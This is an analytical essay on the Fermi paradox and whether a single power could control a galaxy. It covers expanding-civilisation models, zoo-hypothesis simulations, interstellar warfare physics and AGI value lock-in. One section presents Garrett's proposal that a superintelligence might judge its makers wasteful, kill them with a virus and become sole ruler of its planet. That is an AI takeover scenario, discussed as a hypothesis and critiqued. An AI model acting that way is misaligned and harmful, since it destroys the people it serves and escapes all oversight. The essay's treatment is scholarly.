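Critics of Hanson's model accept that humans may be early but deny that this is good evidence for the model. A future takeover can't cause humans to evolve now, so the support has to be statistical. We should expect to be early if expanding civilisations will soon prevent new ones from evolving, but it is a remarkable coincidence if new ones keep appearing for trillions of years. The doomsday argument has the same form. According to it, humanity will probably die out soon, because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live. Many people suspect that something is wrong with that argument, though they disagree about what.

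The critics object to the argument's starting point. To use our date as evidence, you have to imagine knowing all of cosmology, including which planets will be habitable and when, but not knowing the date. Nobody has ever been in that position, so it is very hard to say how plausible the model would seem to someone who was. If it would seem extremely implausible, our earliness might not be strong enough evidence to make it believable.

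The same reasoning can also count against the model. If expanding civilisations fill the universe and last for trillions of years, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to one of them and live much later than we do. It would then be very unlikely for us to live outside them all, near the beginning. The reasoning supports the model if we compare ourselves with other newly evolved civilisations, but undermines it if we compare ourselves with all observers, so we need an independent reason to choose one comparison over the other.

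The critics add that the model separately assumes that civilisations spread fast, last indefinitely, visibly change what they take, stop newcomers and appear according to the power law. The assumption about visibility may be the weakest. A civilisation that expects to meet others might leave its territory looking natural so that its neighbours don't mistake it for a conqueror. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also questions this assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg thought taking the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly.

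Hanson and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that if the changes are real but too subtle for us to have noticed, most of the model still holds, though we can no longer infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky. Astronomers might then find faint circular borders where altered regions end. But if a civilisation could take over the Solar System without our noticing, the model no longer applies, and the nearest expanding power could already be here.

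These objections weaken the case that expanding civilisations exist, but they don't imply that any visible ones are closer than the model estimates. If the model is right, the nearest is probably hundreds of millions of light-years away, and if it is wrong because no civilisation expands, there are none to see.

### Could AI end civilisations early?

Other explanations allow civilisations to be common but short-lived. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI destroys them. AI develops much faster than space travel, so a civilisation has to face superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. Automated weapons might draw rival states into a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide that its makers waste energy and space, and release a deadly virus. Garrett estimates that civilisations detectable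 by radio would therefore last only 100 to 200 years.

He puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. With optimistic values, the other six factors multiply to 0.01 per year, so one new civilisation appears in the galaxy every century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time. Radio telescopes that look at a small patch of sky would almost certainly miss them.

This explains the lack of radio signals but not what happens to the AI. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that machines which replaced their makers should be able to spread between the stars, and that we should see signs of them. Garrett says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel, and he takes their absence as further evidence that something stops civilisations within a few centuries.

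A nuclear war between several powers could destroy the AI systems along with everyone else. But a superintelligence that kills its makers is left in sole control of a planet, which makes it a singleton. The proposal then explains why nobody has come only if this superintelligence also dies or stays at home.

It must do so nearly every time. At Garrett's rate of one civilisation per century, ten million would have arisen in our galaxy in the past billion years. If one in a million of them had left behind an AI that wanted to spread, there would have been ten such AIs, and most would have had time to cross the galaxy many times over.

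Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, offers a reason why machines might never spread. He expects intelligent species to dwindle as they gain control over their own reproduction, and he thinks machines will not become conscious. These machines would remain tools and stop working once their makers had gone. This would apply to every species, as an explanation of this kind must. However, a probe doesn't obviously need to be conscious to keep copying itself. The 30-gram machines in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan only have to follow instructions, so their makers could die out soon after the launch without affecting them.

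Garrett's proposal is more plausible if civilisations are rare to begin with, because AI then doesn't have to destroy ten million of them without exception. But rarity would then explain most of the silence, so the silence would give us little reason to think that AI is especially deadly.

### What sparse origins mean for one power or many

If the nearest expanding civilisation began hundreds of millions of light-years away, we should expect no interference with AI on Earth. Whether it was a singleton or a thousand rival states, it could not interfere before its ships arrived. The absence of interference would then be no evidence about whether superintelligence tends to lead to a single dominant power.

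Internal unity could still affect how many civilisations expand. Hanson and colleagues expect expansion to continue because settlers cannot coordinate over such distances, so some will carry on even if most stop. A singleton that formed while its civilisation was still on one planet could prevent this by forbidding anyone to leave. A divided civilisation would find such a ban much harder to enforce, since any group with enough energy could launch its own probes. If most civilisations came under cautious singletons early, there would be many quiet civilisations for each expanding one, which the model requires for us to have any quiet neighbours in our galaxy.

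The expanding-civilisation model clearly implies many rulers in the universe as a whole. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, if civilisations stop expanding where they meet and keep what they hold. At a million galaxies each, the observable universe has room for about 900,000 domains. Even if each domain had a single ruler, there would be as many rulers as domains, and most of them could never meet.

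## Whether the first civilisation could set the rules for a whole galaxy

The nearest expanding civilisation may be hundreds of millions of light-years away, but older, quieter ones could still exist in the Milky Way. If so, one proposed explanation for their silence is that they know about Earth and follow a common rule to leave it alone. Such a rule works only if everyone obeys it, which raises the question of whether one power or many would control the galaxy. Researchers have used computer simulations to study whether a civilisation could impose its rules on all the others by arriving first.

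### The zoo hypothesis and its weak point

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John A. Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and has set Earth aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes Ball's prediction that we shall never find the others, because they don't want us to and have the technology to make sure of it. These civilisations might think humans too primitive, fear that contact would harm us, or want to study a young civilisation undisturbed. Martyn Fogg's closely related *interdict hypothesis* (1987) holds that civilisations forbid one another to contact newcomers, for the newcomers' sake and their own.

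Both hypotheses need every civilisation to have the same motive, since one message or one spacecraft would end the secrecy. According to the astronomer Duncan Forgan, the policy could hold if only one civilisation is within range of Earth, or if a treaty binds all the civilisations that are. In the first paper of the G-HAT infrared survey, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) use the term *monocultural fallacy* for applying a motive that might fit one culture to every culture of every species. They credit the objection to Hart, who also pointed out that cultures change, so a species that once stayed at home might later have set out.

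A galactic zoo would need a rule against settling Earth, which may have had to hold for billions of years, and a rule against being seen, which could be much more recent. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, points out that our evolutionary history would not be intact if anyone had ever taken over Earth for their own use. Centauri Dreams reports the physicist Amri Wandel's suggestion that the zoo's keepers would have needed to hide for only a few hundred or a few thousand years if they cared only about technological societies.

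Crawford thinks the choice is "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological species have always been very rare. He leans towards rarity because he sees no reason why many species would all keep the same rules. However, they would have a reason if one species were in charge.

A search for alien debris might work even if the keepers hide well. Crawford suggests looking in lunar soil for specks about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which the keepers might be unable to stop. If astronomers found many specks of artificial alloys on the Moon but still no signals, it would suggest that civilisations had been common and something had kept them quiet.

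### A first civilisation with a long head start

Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, suggested how a common rule could arise. Planets like Earth began forming about 9.3 billion years ago. If life elsewhere took as long to develop as it did here, intelligent species could have existed for the past 5 billion years. Hair drew random dates of emergence from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and measured the gaps between successive civilisations. The earliest dates come from the thin end of the curve, where they are far apart, so the first civilisation can be alone for a very long time, even in a galaxy that later becomes crowded.

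Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, reports that the first civilisation in Hair's model was alone for up to 300 million years. Hair ran each setting 100 times. When Forgan ran the same model 10,000 times, the longest time alone was about 2 billion years.

With such a head start, the first civilisation could reach the second one's planet before anyone there had evolved, even in slow ships. Hair suggested that it might establish a taboo against colonising inhabited worlds and pass it on to every newcomer. According to the extracts in Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), the civilisation that set the rules would need to be the first to spread its doctrine and control over a large part of the galaxy, but not the first to arise. The tradition might also outlive its founders. Hair concluded that either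 we are alone in the galaxy, or someone has passed this way and deliberately left us alone.

Later civilisations would keep the same rule because they had learned it from the first, so the zoo hypothesis would no longer depend on coincidence. If they also enforced the rule, they could count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, which includes a shared moral code as well as a single ruler.

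### How distance could break the chain

Forgan objected that Hair had considered when civilisations arise but not where. No influence can travel faster than light. If two civilisations emerge at nearly the same time on opposite sides of the galaxy, the younger will have developed its own customs before it hears from the older, which breaks the chain of influence from one civilisation to the next.

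To measure this, he defined a quantity *H* for each pair of successive civilisations:

*H* = *c*²*t*² − *d*²

Here *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the time between when the two civilisations emerge and *d* is the distance between their planets. A signal from the older civilisation can arrive before the younger one emerges if *H* is positive, but arrives too late if *H* is negative.

Forgan scattered civilisations at random around a ring 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre. (A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years, and the Sun is roughly 8 kiloparsecs from the centre.) *H* kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain broke repeatedly. He then ran two simulations based on the ages and positions of real kinds of stars. In the sparser one, gaps between civilisations could reach about 300 million years, but the chain still broke at least once in each of the 30 runs. In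 the more crowded one, the chain never really formed. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) likewise treats the finite speed of light as a problem for coordinated silence.

The principle is sound, but Forgan's numbers don't fit the formula. He measures distance in kiloparsecs and time in millions of years, so light should cover about 307 kiloparsecs per million years. A gap of a million years should then give an *H* of about 94,000, wherever in the ring the two planets are. Gaps in the crowded simulation reach about a million years, yet *H* there almost never rises much above zero. He also equates an *H* of 2,000 with a head start of about 50 million years, when it should be about 150,000 years. Both results would make sense if the simulated light had travelled hundreds of times too slowly, which would break the chain far too often.

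### One galactic club or several cliques

Forgan's next model, in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), counts how many separate groups of civilisations would form. It places civilisations in a wider ring, 6 to 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre and 2 kiloparsecs thick, with more of them near the inner edge because stars are denser there. It draws each civilisation's date of emergence and lifetime from Gaussian distributions, with the lifetime starting when the civilisation becomes able to communicate.

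Two civilisations are connected if they pass two tests. A light signal from the older must reach the younger one's planet before the younger emerges, and both must be able to communicate before either dies out. The program then sorts the civilisations into groups:

1. It lists them in order of emergence and makes the first the leader of a group.
2. It tests every other civilisation against that leader, and those that are connected to it join the group.
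3. The earliest civilisation left over becomes the leader of a new group.
4. It repeats this until everyone belongs to a group.

Forgan ran the program 30 times for each setting and averaged the results. A single group would be a "galactic club" that could agree on a common rule, while several groups would be "galactic cliques" with separate traditions. Because only links to the leader count, the program can put a civilisation in a separate group even if it is connected to every member except the leader.

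Two random points in the ring are, on average, roughly 10 kiloparsecs (32,600 light-years) apart. If two civilisations are this far apart and the older emerges 10,000 years before the younger, its first signal has covered less than a third of the distance when the younger emerges. If the older emerges a million years earlier, its signal arrives 967,400 years too early, and if it lasts only 100,000 years, it has been extinct for 900,000 years when the younger emerges.

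| Gap between emergences | When the older one's first signal arrives | Connected if the older lasts 100,000 years? | Connected if the older never dies out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 22,600 years after the younger emerges | No | No |
| 50,000 years | 17,400 years before | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000,000 years | 967,400 years before | No, it died out 900,000 years earlier | Yes |

Mortal civilisations at this distance therefore have a narrow window, because they must emerge far enough apart in time for light to travel between them, but not so far apart that the older one no longer exists.

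Forgan first gave civilisations an average lifetime of 100,000 years and varied their number. When their dates of emergence had a standard deviation of 1 million years, the number of groups settled at three, give or take one, once there were more than 1,000 civilisations. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilisation was on its own until there were more than 300.

Forgan then fixed the number of civilisations at 500 and varied their lifetimes. A single club formed only if civilisations were long-lived, and it formed more easily when they emerged at around the same time. Forgan thinks such close timing is unlikely, because something would have to synchronise evolution on planets thousands of light-years apart. Even a gamma-ray burst, which can sterilise planets, would affect only part of the ring.

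Forgan's paper gives three different figures for how long civilisations must last to form one club: more than about 250,000 years in the results, much more than a million in the conclusion, and several million in the summary. The figure of several million fits his rule best. If 500 civilisations emerge at times with a standard deviation of 1 million years, the first and last emerge about 6 million years apart, and the first must survive for nearly all of that time to be connected to the last. By the same rule, a thousand civilisations that each last 100,000 years should form dozens of groups rather than three. His exact counts are therefore doubtful, though it is easy to see why short lifetimes would split a galaxy into many groups.

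### If the members are machines that last

Forgan's lifetime and close-arrival conditions are both needed because the leader must survive until the last newcomer appears. If the members are machine civilisations that never die out, neither condition is needed, and only the travel time of light can keep two of them out of contact.

Light takes about 65,000 years to cross the ring, which is 20 kiloparsecs wide. Any two lasting civilisations that emerge more than 65,000 years apart are therefore connected, wherever they are in the ring. Even if emergence times have a standard deviation of only 1 million years, about 98 per cent of all pairs are connected.

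A single club also requires every civilisation to be connected to the first. With 500 civilisations, the second typically emerges about 0.3 standard deviations after the first. The chance that another civilisation emerges before the first one's signal reaches it is then roughly as follows.

| Standard deviation of emergence dates | Typical time between the first and second | Chance of more than one group |
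|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 300,000 years | 1 in 10 |
| 10 million years | 3 million years | 1 in 100 |
| 100 million years | 30 million years | 1 in 1,000 |

Forgan found that a club forms most easily when civilisations emerge close together in time. For lasting civilisations, however, a wider spread makes a club easier to form, because the first one's signal has more time to arrive. If the first is alone for 300 million years, as Hair thought possible, its signal reaches every planet in the ring long before anyone else emerges, so there can be only one group.

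If the first civilisation lasts, later ones can be short-lived, because the first can contact each newcomer directly. In his 2011 paper, Forgan allows that one long-lived civilisation could "repair" the chain wherever it broke, but he considers this improbable because that civilisation would have to be among the earliest. That would not be much of a coincidence if most civilisations build superintelligence and most superintelligences last.

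He says in his later paper that a single ancient, long-lived civilisation would still leave several cliques. However, he tested this by giving lifetimes a low average and a wide spread, which produces a few long-lived civilisations but doesn't ensure that the first is one of them. By his own rule, a first civilisation that never died out would be connected to every civilisation that emerged more than 65,000 years after it.

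*Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations* (Lares, Funes and Gramajo, 2020) reports a larger set of simulations, with more than 158,000 runs across 5,204 combinations of settings. The results also suggest that the chance of contact depends more on how long civilisations last than on how many there are. Where simulated civilisations were numerous and long-lived, many newcomers were already within range of another's signals when they first became able to listen.

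Lares and colleagues also limited how far a signal could travel before it became too weak to detect, while Forgan let signals cross the whole galaxy. The longest range they tried was 10 kiloparsecs, only half the width of Forgan's ring. Contact was much rarer at 1 kiloparsec. A first civilisation would therefore need very powerful transmitters or a network of relay stations, and it would have to send craft to build the relays.

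They also count signals from civilisations that have already died out. In their example, two civilisations are 100 light-years apart, each lasts 50 years, and the second emerges 80 years after the first. The second hears the first for 30 years, but the first no longer exists and never learned of the second. A dead civilisation could pass on a rule this way, but it couldn't punish anyone for breaking it.

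### Travel, conquest and obedience

These models describe which civilisations could have heard from which others. They leave out travel and conquest, and they don't show whether a newcomer that hears a rule will follow it.

Ships take longer than signals, so a ruler that relies on ships needs a longer head start. A probe at half the speed of light, which Armstrong and Sandberg considered feasible, would cross the ring in about 130,000 years. A ship at 1 per cent of light speed would take 6.5 million years. Settlement is slower still, because each colony has to grow before it can send out others. Centauri Dreams reports a later model by Hair and Andrew Hedman in which settlers who travel at no more than 1 per cent of light speed occupy the galaxy in less than 50 million years. The largest region they leave empty is roughly 30 light-years across.

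A first civilisation with 300 million years to itself could therefore have visited every star long before anyone else emerged. If the second emerged after 3 million years, slow ships would often arrive too late, but fast probes would usually arrive in time. In either case, the first civilisation would have an enormous advantage, because it would meet each newcomer while the newcomer was still confined to one planet, and it might never have to fight an equal.

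Conquest alone wouldn't produce a zoo, because a conqueror would normally take Earth too. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) describes a simulation in which one civilisation dominated the galaxy but left a small one alive, because the dominant one had run out of colonisation attempts or suitable planets nearby. A civilisation could fill the galaxy only if each settled planet founded more than three colonies. With fewer, civilisations died out or stalled after taking a small part of it. The paper treats the small civilisation's survival as support for the zoo hypothesis, but it's a poor match, because a conqueror that has merely stopped expanding has no reason to hide and doesn't prevent anyone else from making contact.

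Civilisations that hear a rule may still disobey it. Forgan acknowledges that a group might abandon its treaties as members join or conditions change, and that groups with different traditions might meet and agree to disagree. He concludes that if a zoo does rest on a uniform galaxy-wide policy, somebody probably imposed it, perhaps against others' wishes. On that view, a galaxy full of quiet civilisations suggests a power able to enforce its decisions.

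Enforcement would be difficult to hide. In Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024), the science fiction writer James Cambias argues that the keepers of a zoo must warn other civilisations to stay out, because if they shot at approaching ships, the ships' owners might shoot back. He also expects any civilisation capable of large interstellar operations to give off heat and radio waves that the zoo's inhabitants would detect. War would be less of a risk for a ruler with a head start of millions of years, because no rival would have had a chance to grow. Detection would be more likely for a civilisation that uses the energy of many stars than for one that keeps a small, dormant monitor near each inhabited planet.

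The zoo hypothesis also conflicts with the way newcomers are supposed to learn the rules. In Forgan's models, a newcomer joins the common culture because the older civilisation's signals are already arriving when it first becomes able to detect them. Humans have listened for such signals since 1960 and have received no instructions. If a ruler exists, it has not yet taught us its rules, so we can't deliberately obey them. A broadcast or a probe from Earth could reveal us to another young civilisation that was also supposed to be left alone. To prevent this, the ruler would have to contact us before we sent anything or intercept whatever we sent.

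To do either, it would need something already stationed near Earth and near every other planet with a young civilisation. Two monitors on opposite sides of the ring would need about 130,000 years to exchange a question and an answer, so each would have to decide for itself when to act while still applying the same rule as all the others.

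## How far one power could reach, and how long it could last

A civilisation with a long head start could occupy a whole galaxy before any other civilisation was there. Its ability to take galaxies that others already occupied would depend on the physics of war over very long distances. It might not remain a single power, since that would depend on how well it could keep its distant outposts working toward the same goals.

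### Lasers

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) analyses a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which is about 2.5 million light-years away. Millidge assumes that a single power runs each galaxy, uses the energy of all its stars and has invented everything worth inventing, and that wormholes and faster-than-light travel are impossible. He concludes that such a war is strongly defence-dominant, meaning that a galaxy is far easier to hold than to take. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presented the same case in a 2026 video.

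The first weapon is a laser, whose beams could be aimed at one point from collectors around a galaxy's stars. The target would get no warning because the beams travel as fast as the light that would reveal them. Millidge supposes a total power of 10³⁵ watts, roughly one per cent of the Milky Way's starlight. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so it would take about a thousandth of a second. Millidge's figure of 10 microseconds and Wiblin's "few microseconds" are at least a hundred times too short.

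The mirrors are a bigger problem. Light spreads out as it travels, and the width of the spot is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. Focusing infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre on an Earth-sized planet from as far away as Andromeda would take a mirror about two million kilometres wide, wider than the Sun. Millidge writes of apertures thousands of kilometres across and targets only a few hundred kilometres across. But he also says that a telescope would need to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun to make out a one-kilometre object in Andromeda. The same law applies to telescopes and lasers, so by his own figure, hitting a target a few hundred kilometres wide would take a mirror tens of millions of kilometres wide.

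*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a critique of Millidge's physics, makes the same objection but overstates it. Its mirror of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres would be needed only for targets tens to hundreds of metres wide.

A power that can surround stars with collectors could probably build the mirror for a planet, which would have about a hundred-thousandth of the area of a Dyson sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. It could instead use many mirrors 1,000 kilometres wide, each lighting up a region about 24 million kilometres across. Earth would intercept only a tiny part of the combined 10³⁵-watt beam, but that would still be enough to destroy it in about an hour. Because a planet's orbit is predictable, the attacker could set the firing schedule thousands of years ahead, so the critique's objection that stars spread across a galaxy can't be coordinated during a battle matters little here.

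Moving targets are much harder to hit. The attacker sees a space habitat in Andromeda as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If the habitat changes its speed by 10 metres per second at the start of those 5 million years, it will be about 0.17 light-years from its predicted position when the beam arrives, ignoring gravity. If the attacker spreads all 10³⁵ watts over every place the habitat could be, the light there will be only about nine times as strong as sunlight on Earth. If the habitat changes its speed by 100 metres per second instead, the light will be less than a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

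Millidge therefore advises a cautious power to leave its stars and planets, draw the hydrogen out of the stars, and share it among billions of habitats that fuse it for energy and keep changing course at random. This wastes some energy and slows thinking, because signals take longer to pass between scattered computers. The critique points out that the habitats would give off as much heat as before, so an attacker could still see them, but only where they had been millions of years earlier. Millidge also suggests sheltering behind a black hole, which seems a bad idea because, as the critique notes, a black hole's gravity bends light around it and can concentrate the beam on the far side.

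### Projectiles

The second weapon is a solid object that hits its target at close to the speed of light. It can carry sensors and small engines, so unlike a laser beam, it can detect a moving habitat on approach and steer towards it. But the light from its launch reaches the target first.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Flight time over 2.5 million light-years | Warning if the defender sees the launch |
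|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 million years | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 2.78 million years | 278,000 years |
| 99% | 2.53 million years | 25,000 years |

Millidge and Wiblin both give 250,000 years for a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed, which is slightly too low. The warning shrinks quickly if nobody sees the launch. At that speed it is always about 11 per cent of the time light takes from the place where the projectile first shows up. A defender who spots it 1,000 light-years away has 111 years, and one who spots it a light-hour away has under seven minutes. (The critique allows 4,000 seconds in the second case, but the light that reveals the projectile uses up 3,600 of them.)

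The defender can make the projectile miss with a small sideways push instead of destroying it, and space is so empty that the projectile will probably never hit anything else. The critique disputes that this would take little energy. It estimates that a laser would need about 10²⁰ joules to push a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres off course. With the shorter warning time, the push would have to be ten times as hard, which raises the energy to about 10²¹ joules. But accelerating that projectile to 90 per cent of light speed takes at least 10²⁶ joules, so even on the critique's figures the attacker uses about 100,000 times as much energy as the defender.

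An attacker could try to saturate the defences by making many projectiles arrive together. If it launched the first ones at 80 per cent of light speed and the last at 90 per cent, it could keep launching for 347,000 years and have them all land in the same year. An equally powerful defender who had to deflect them all in that year would need about three times its annual energy output. So a saturation attack could work only against a defender who had failed to prepare. The light from the first launches would arrive 625,000 years before the projectiles, so the defender would have plenty of time to store energy and build more lasers.

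Attackers could make their projectiles harder to detect by keeping them cold, sending decoys and splitting each projectile into fragments near its target. To detect them, defenders could place sensors far outside their galaxy and lay clouds of dust across the likely routes, since a fast object glows when it hits dust. Millidge thinks the defenders would probably win this contest.

### Invasion fleets and the patchwork of galaxies

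Projectiles can wreck a galaxy, but only ships that stop there can occupy it, and slowing down makes them easy to see. A rocket has to point its exhaust forwards to slow down, and Millidge expects a large fleet to do this for thousands of years in full view of the defenders. A magnetic sail, which brakes against the thin gas between galaxies, would save fuel but would also give off radiation. On arrival, the fleet would face an enemy with all its industry nearby, while its own supplies were millions of years away.

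An attacker would therefore send ships last, after a long bombardment. The ships might be small probes that hid in the wreckage, copied themselves and built lasers. Lasers inside the defender's galaxy would be far more dangerous than distant ones because they would be aimed using information only hundreds or thousands of years out of date. To be safe, the defender would have to track almost every object in its galaxy, even while under fire.

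Millidge and Wiblin predict a lasting division in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Wars would be brief and early, and would happen only where two groups of settlers reached a galaxy at about the same time. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy's resources than by attacking its neighbours. Millidge and Wiblin allow for exceptions, such as an attacker that hates the other side enough to ignore its own losses.

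The smallest stars shine for trillions of years, so a second galaxy would be worth far more than all the energy an attacker could use in a million years of war. Invasion would therefore be a mistake only if a prepared defender were almost impossible to dislodge. On known physics, that seems likely when the two sides are equal and millions of light-years apart. After the corrections to Millidge's numbers, the delays are still long and deflection is still easy, and small targets are even safer than he thought because the lasers focus less tightly.

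The assumption that the two sides are equal is harder to defend, because older powers may be much larger. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a civilisation that began expanding two billion years ago could now hold millions of galaxies. If it attacked a single galaxy from just a few hundred of its nearest ones, the defender's advantage might not be enough. Age alone would help less, since a power that has run out of things to invent gains nothing from another billion years of research.

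Our knowledge of physics may also be incomplete. A stealthier engine would help the attacker, unless the defender had a sensor that could detect it. Wormholes could let an invader bring its whole industry through a single probe, but they would also let the defender move its forces instantly. The analysis can't account for the odds of such discoveries, so it is best read as applying to physics as we know it.

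Attackers and defenders are also much more evenly matched in a war inside a galaxy. If two powers are five light-years apart, an attacker's information is only ten years out of date when its beam arrives. The habitat that changed its speed by 10 metres per second is then about three million kilometres from its predicted position, and the area the beam has to cover is 250 billion times smaller than in the war with Andromeda. Millidge thinks the defender still has a small advantage at this range. The argument that different galaxies would stay under different powers therefore gives little reason to expect the same of stars within a galaxy, and one power might still conquer the rest of its own galaxy.

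### No protection for newcomers

Defence takes few resources only for a power that has spread out and prepared. Humans live on one planet, whose position an enemy could calculate millions of years ahead. Millidge says we would still be very vulnerable after settling several planets and starting on our first Dyson sphere, because these would also be on predictable orbits.

An attacker could devastate Earth without a laser powerful enough to vaporise it. A projectile of about 4,000 tonnes at 90 per cent of light speed would carry roughly as much energy as the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The Sun gives off that much energy in about a thousandth of a second. A machine already in the Solar System would need even less energy, because it could push an asteroid onto a collision course.

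Two mature powers might therefore leave each other alone for billions of years because neither could win, while either could remove a newcomer at almost no cost. This helps whoever came first. Its equals can't easily dislodge it, and it can stop new equals from forming inside its domain if it wants to. (Wiblin treats the fact that nobody has destroyed Earth as evidence that no hostile power is near.)

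An attacker would have to strike before its target spread out. Wiblin expects that humans could place backup settlements on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. A power more than 500 light-years away could not see the first signs of our technology and strike within that period unless it already had machines nearby. Without them, it would have to attack planets that showed signs of life but not yet of technology. Earth's forests and atmosphere have shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. A large enough telescope could have seen them from another galaxy, though an observer in Andromeda today would see Earth as it was before our species existed.

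### Keeping the same goals for millions of years

A power that nobody can conquer may still change from within. Human governments change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence could remove this cause of change. Machines could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and machine-run institutions could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

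The first part of the claim rests on digital copying. Suppose a power stores its goals in a file of a trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. Once a year, a machine compares the copies and resets every bit to the majority value. With three copies, a bit would change permanently if it flipped in two of them in the same year, which would happen to about three bits a year. With nine copies, the same bit would have to flip in five, and the chance of this happening even once in a trillion years is about 1 in 8,000.

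The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a war or an exploding star could destroy all nine at once. The power would therefore also keep sets of copies far apart. On this view, only a deliberate act or a catastrophe that reached every set could interrupt the regime.

An exact copy of a goal can still produce different behaviour if its readers come to understand the words differently. Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme remedy of forbidding any reasoning that might change the regime's values, which would halt progress in philosophy. One objection is that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so a regime that stopped thinking about them might fall behind its rivals or have an accident. These risks would be lower for a power that had already invented everything useful.

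Outside threats may also fade with time. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry other groups of galaxies out of reach, and after that no one from outside could arrive. A regime that lasted until then would face threats only from its own members.

### Distance and disobedience

Exact copying is especially important for a galactic power because it can't supervise its outposts. If an outpost 50,000 light-years away rebelled, the centre's response would not arrive for 100,000 years. By then the rebels could have scattered into moving habitats and become as hard to remove as any other prepared defender.

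Perfect obedience seems unrealistic. For a 50% chance that none of 100 billion star systems rebels in a billion years, each system's chance of rebelling would have to be below about 1 in 10²⁰ per year. But a singleton doesn't need perfect obedience if it can contain rebels quickly. Loyal systems five light-years away would see a rebellion after five years, and they would outnumber the rebels in a kind of war that gives defenders only a small advantage. They would have to apply a common rule without waiting for orders, like the monitors in a galactic zoo.

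A galactic singleton would then look more like a shared policy with local enforcement than a government. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include this. If enforcement fails in enough places, the galaxy ends up with many powers.

The philosopher Phil Torres expects colonies to fear and attack each other because no central authority could keep order between them. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this view largely flawed. Millidge's analysis supports that objection for colonies in different galaxies, but much less for colonies around neighbouring stars.

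### Burning the cosmic commons

Even without rebels, expansion may gradually change what settlers want. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who vary in their values, act independently and can claim any empty star system by arriving first. In his model, the settlers at the frontier will eventually be descendants of those who moved fastest, whatever their founders wanted.

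In his model, a colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that each try to found another colony. The number of seeds that reach the next region is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is what the colony can spend on launches, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is how many seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. Settlers at the frontier maximise their average speed, including the time they spend growing at each stop. The only limit is that *G* must not fall below 1, or they die out.

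Hanson shows that colonies at the frontier end up founding exactly one new colony each on average (*G* = 1). If some could found two, they could instead send their seeds sooner, with fewer resources, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would then overtake the others and become the new frontier. Nearly all of a colony's effort therefore goes into the next jump, and much of it into making seeds tougher. If the danger is constant along the way and only one seed in a trillion survives, a seed tough enough to halve that danger survives one time in a million. Halving the danger again raises the figure to one in a thousand.

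Settlers who fall behind and keep the same values will hurry to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The settlers would take whatever supports rapid growth but wouldn't stay to build Dyson spheres or lasting societies. Such a wave could have crossed our part of the galaxy long ago and left it quiet, with no ruler behind it. The model also predicts a visible wall of activity far away and some missing resources and abandoned equipment nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for rapid growth starts by dismantling Mercury, which is still intact, so the Sun would have to be one of the few stars the wave missed.

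Hanson said that perhaps the most serious omission from the model was slower settlers, people with different values who could follow the first wave and use what it left behind. He also didn't model colonies that coordinate or enforce property rights, as a singleton would try to do.

In his email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson considered how hard it would be to police a frontier. He wrote that once some colonists get ahead of the colonisation wave, the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. The police would have to travel faster than settlers who are already going as fast as anyone can sustain. A singleton would therefore have to prevent unauthorised launches or keep its own probes at the front. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

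Selection for speed need not remove other goals. A singleton could tell its probes to expand as fast as possible and turn to their real purpose only when nothing was left to claim. A probe already has to carry maps, designs and an AI, so the extra instructions would add almost nothing to its mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can travel, so small differences in speed can't accumulate indefinitely.

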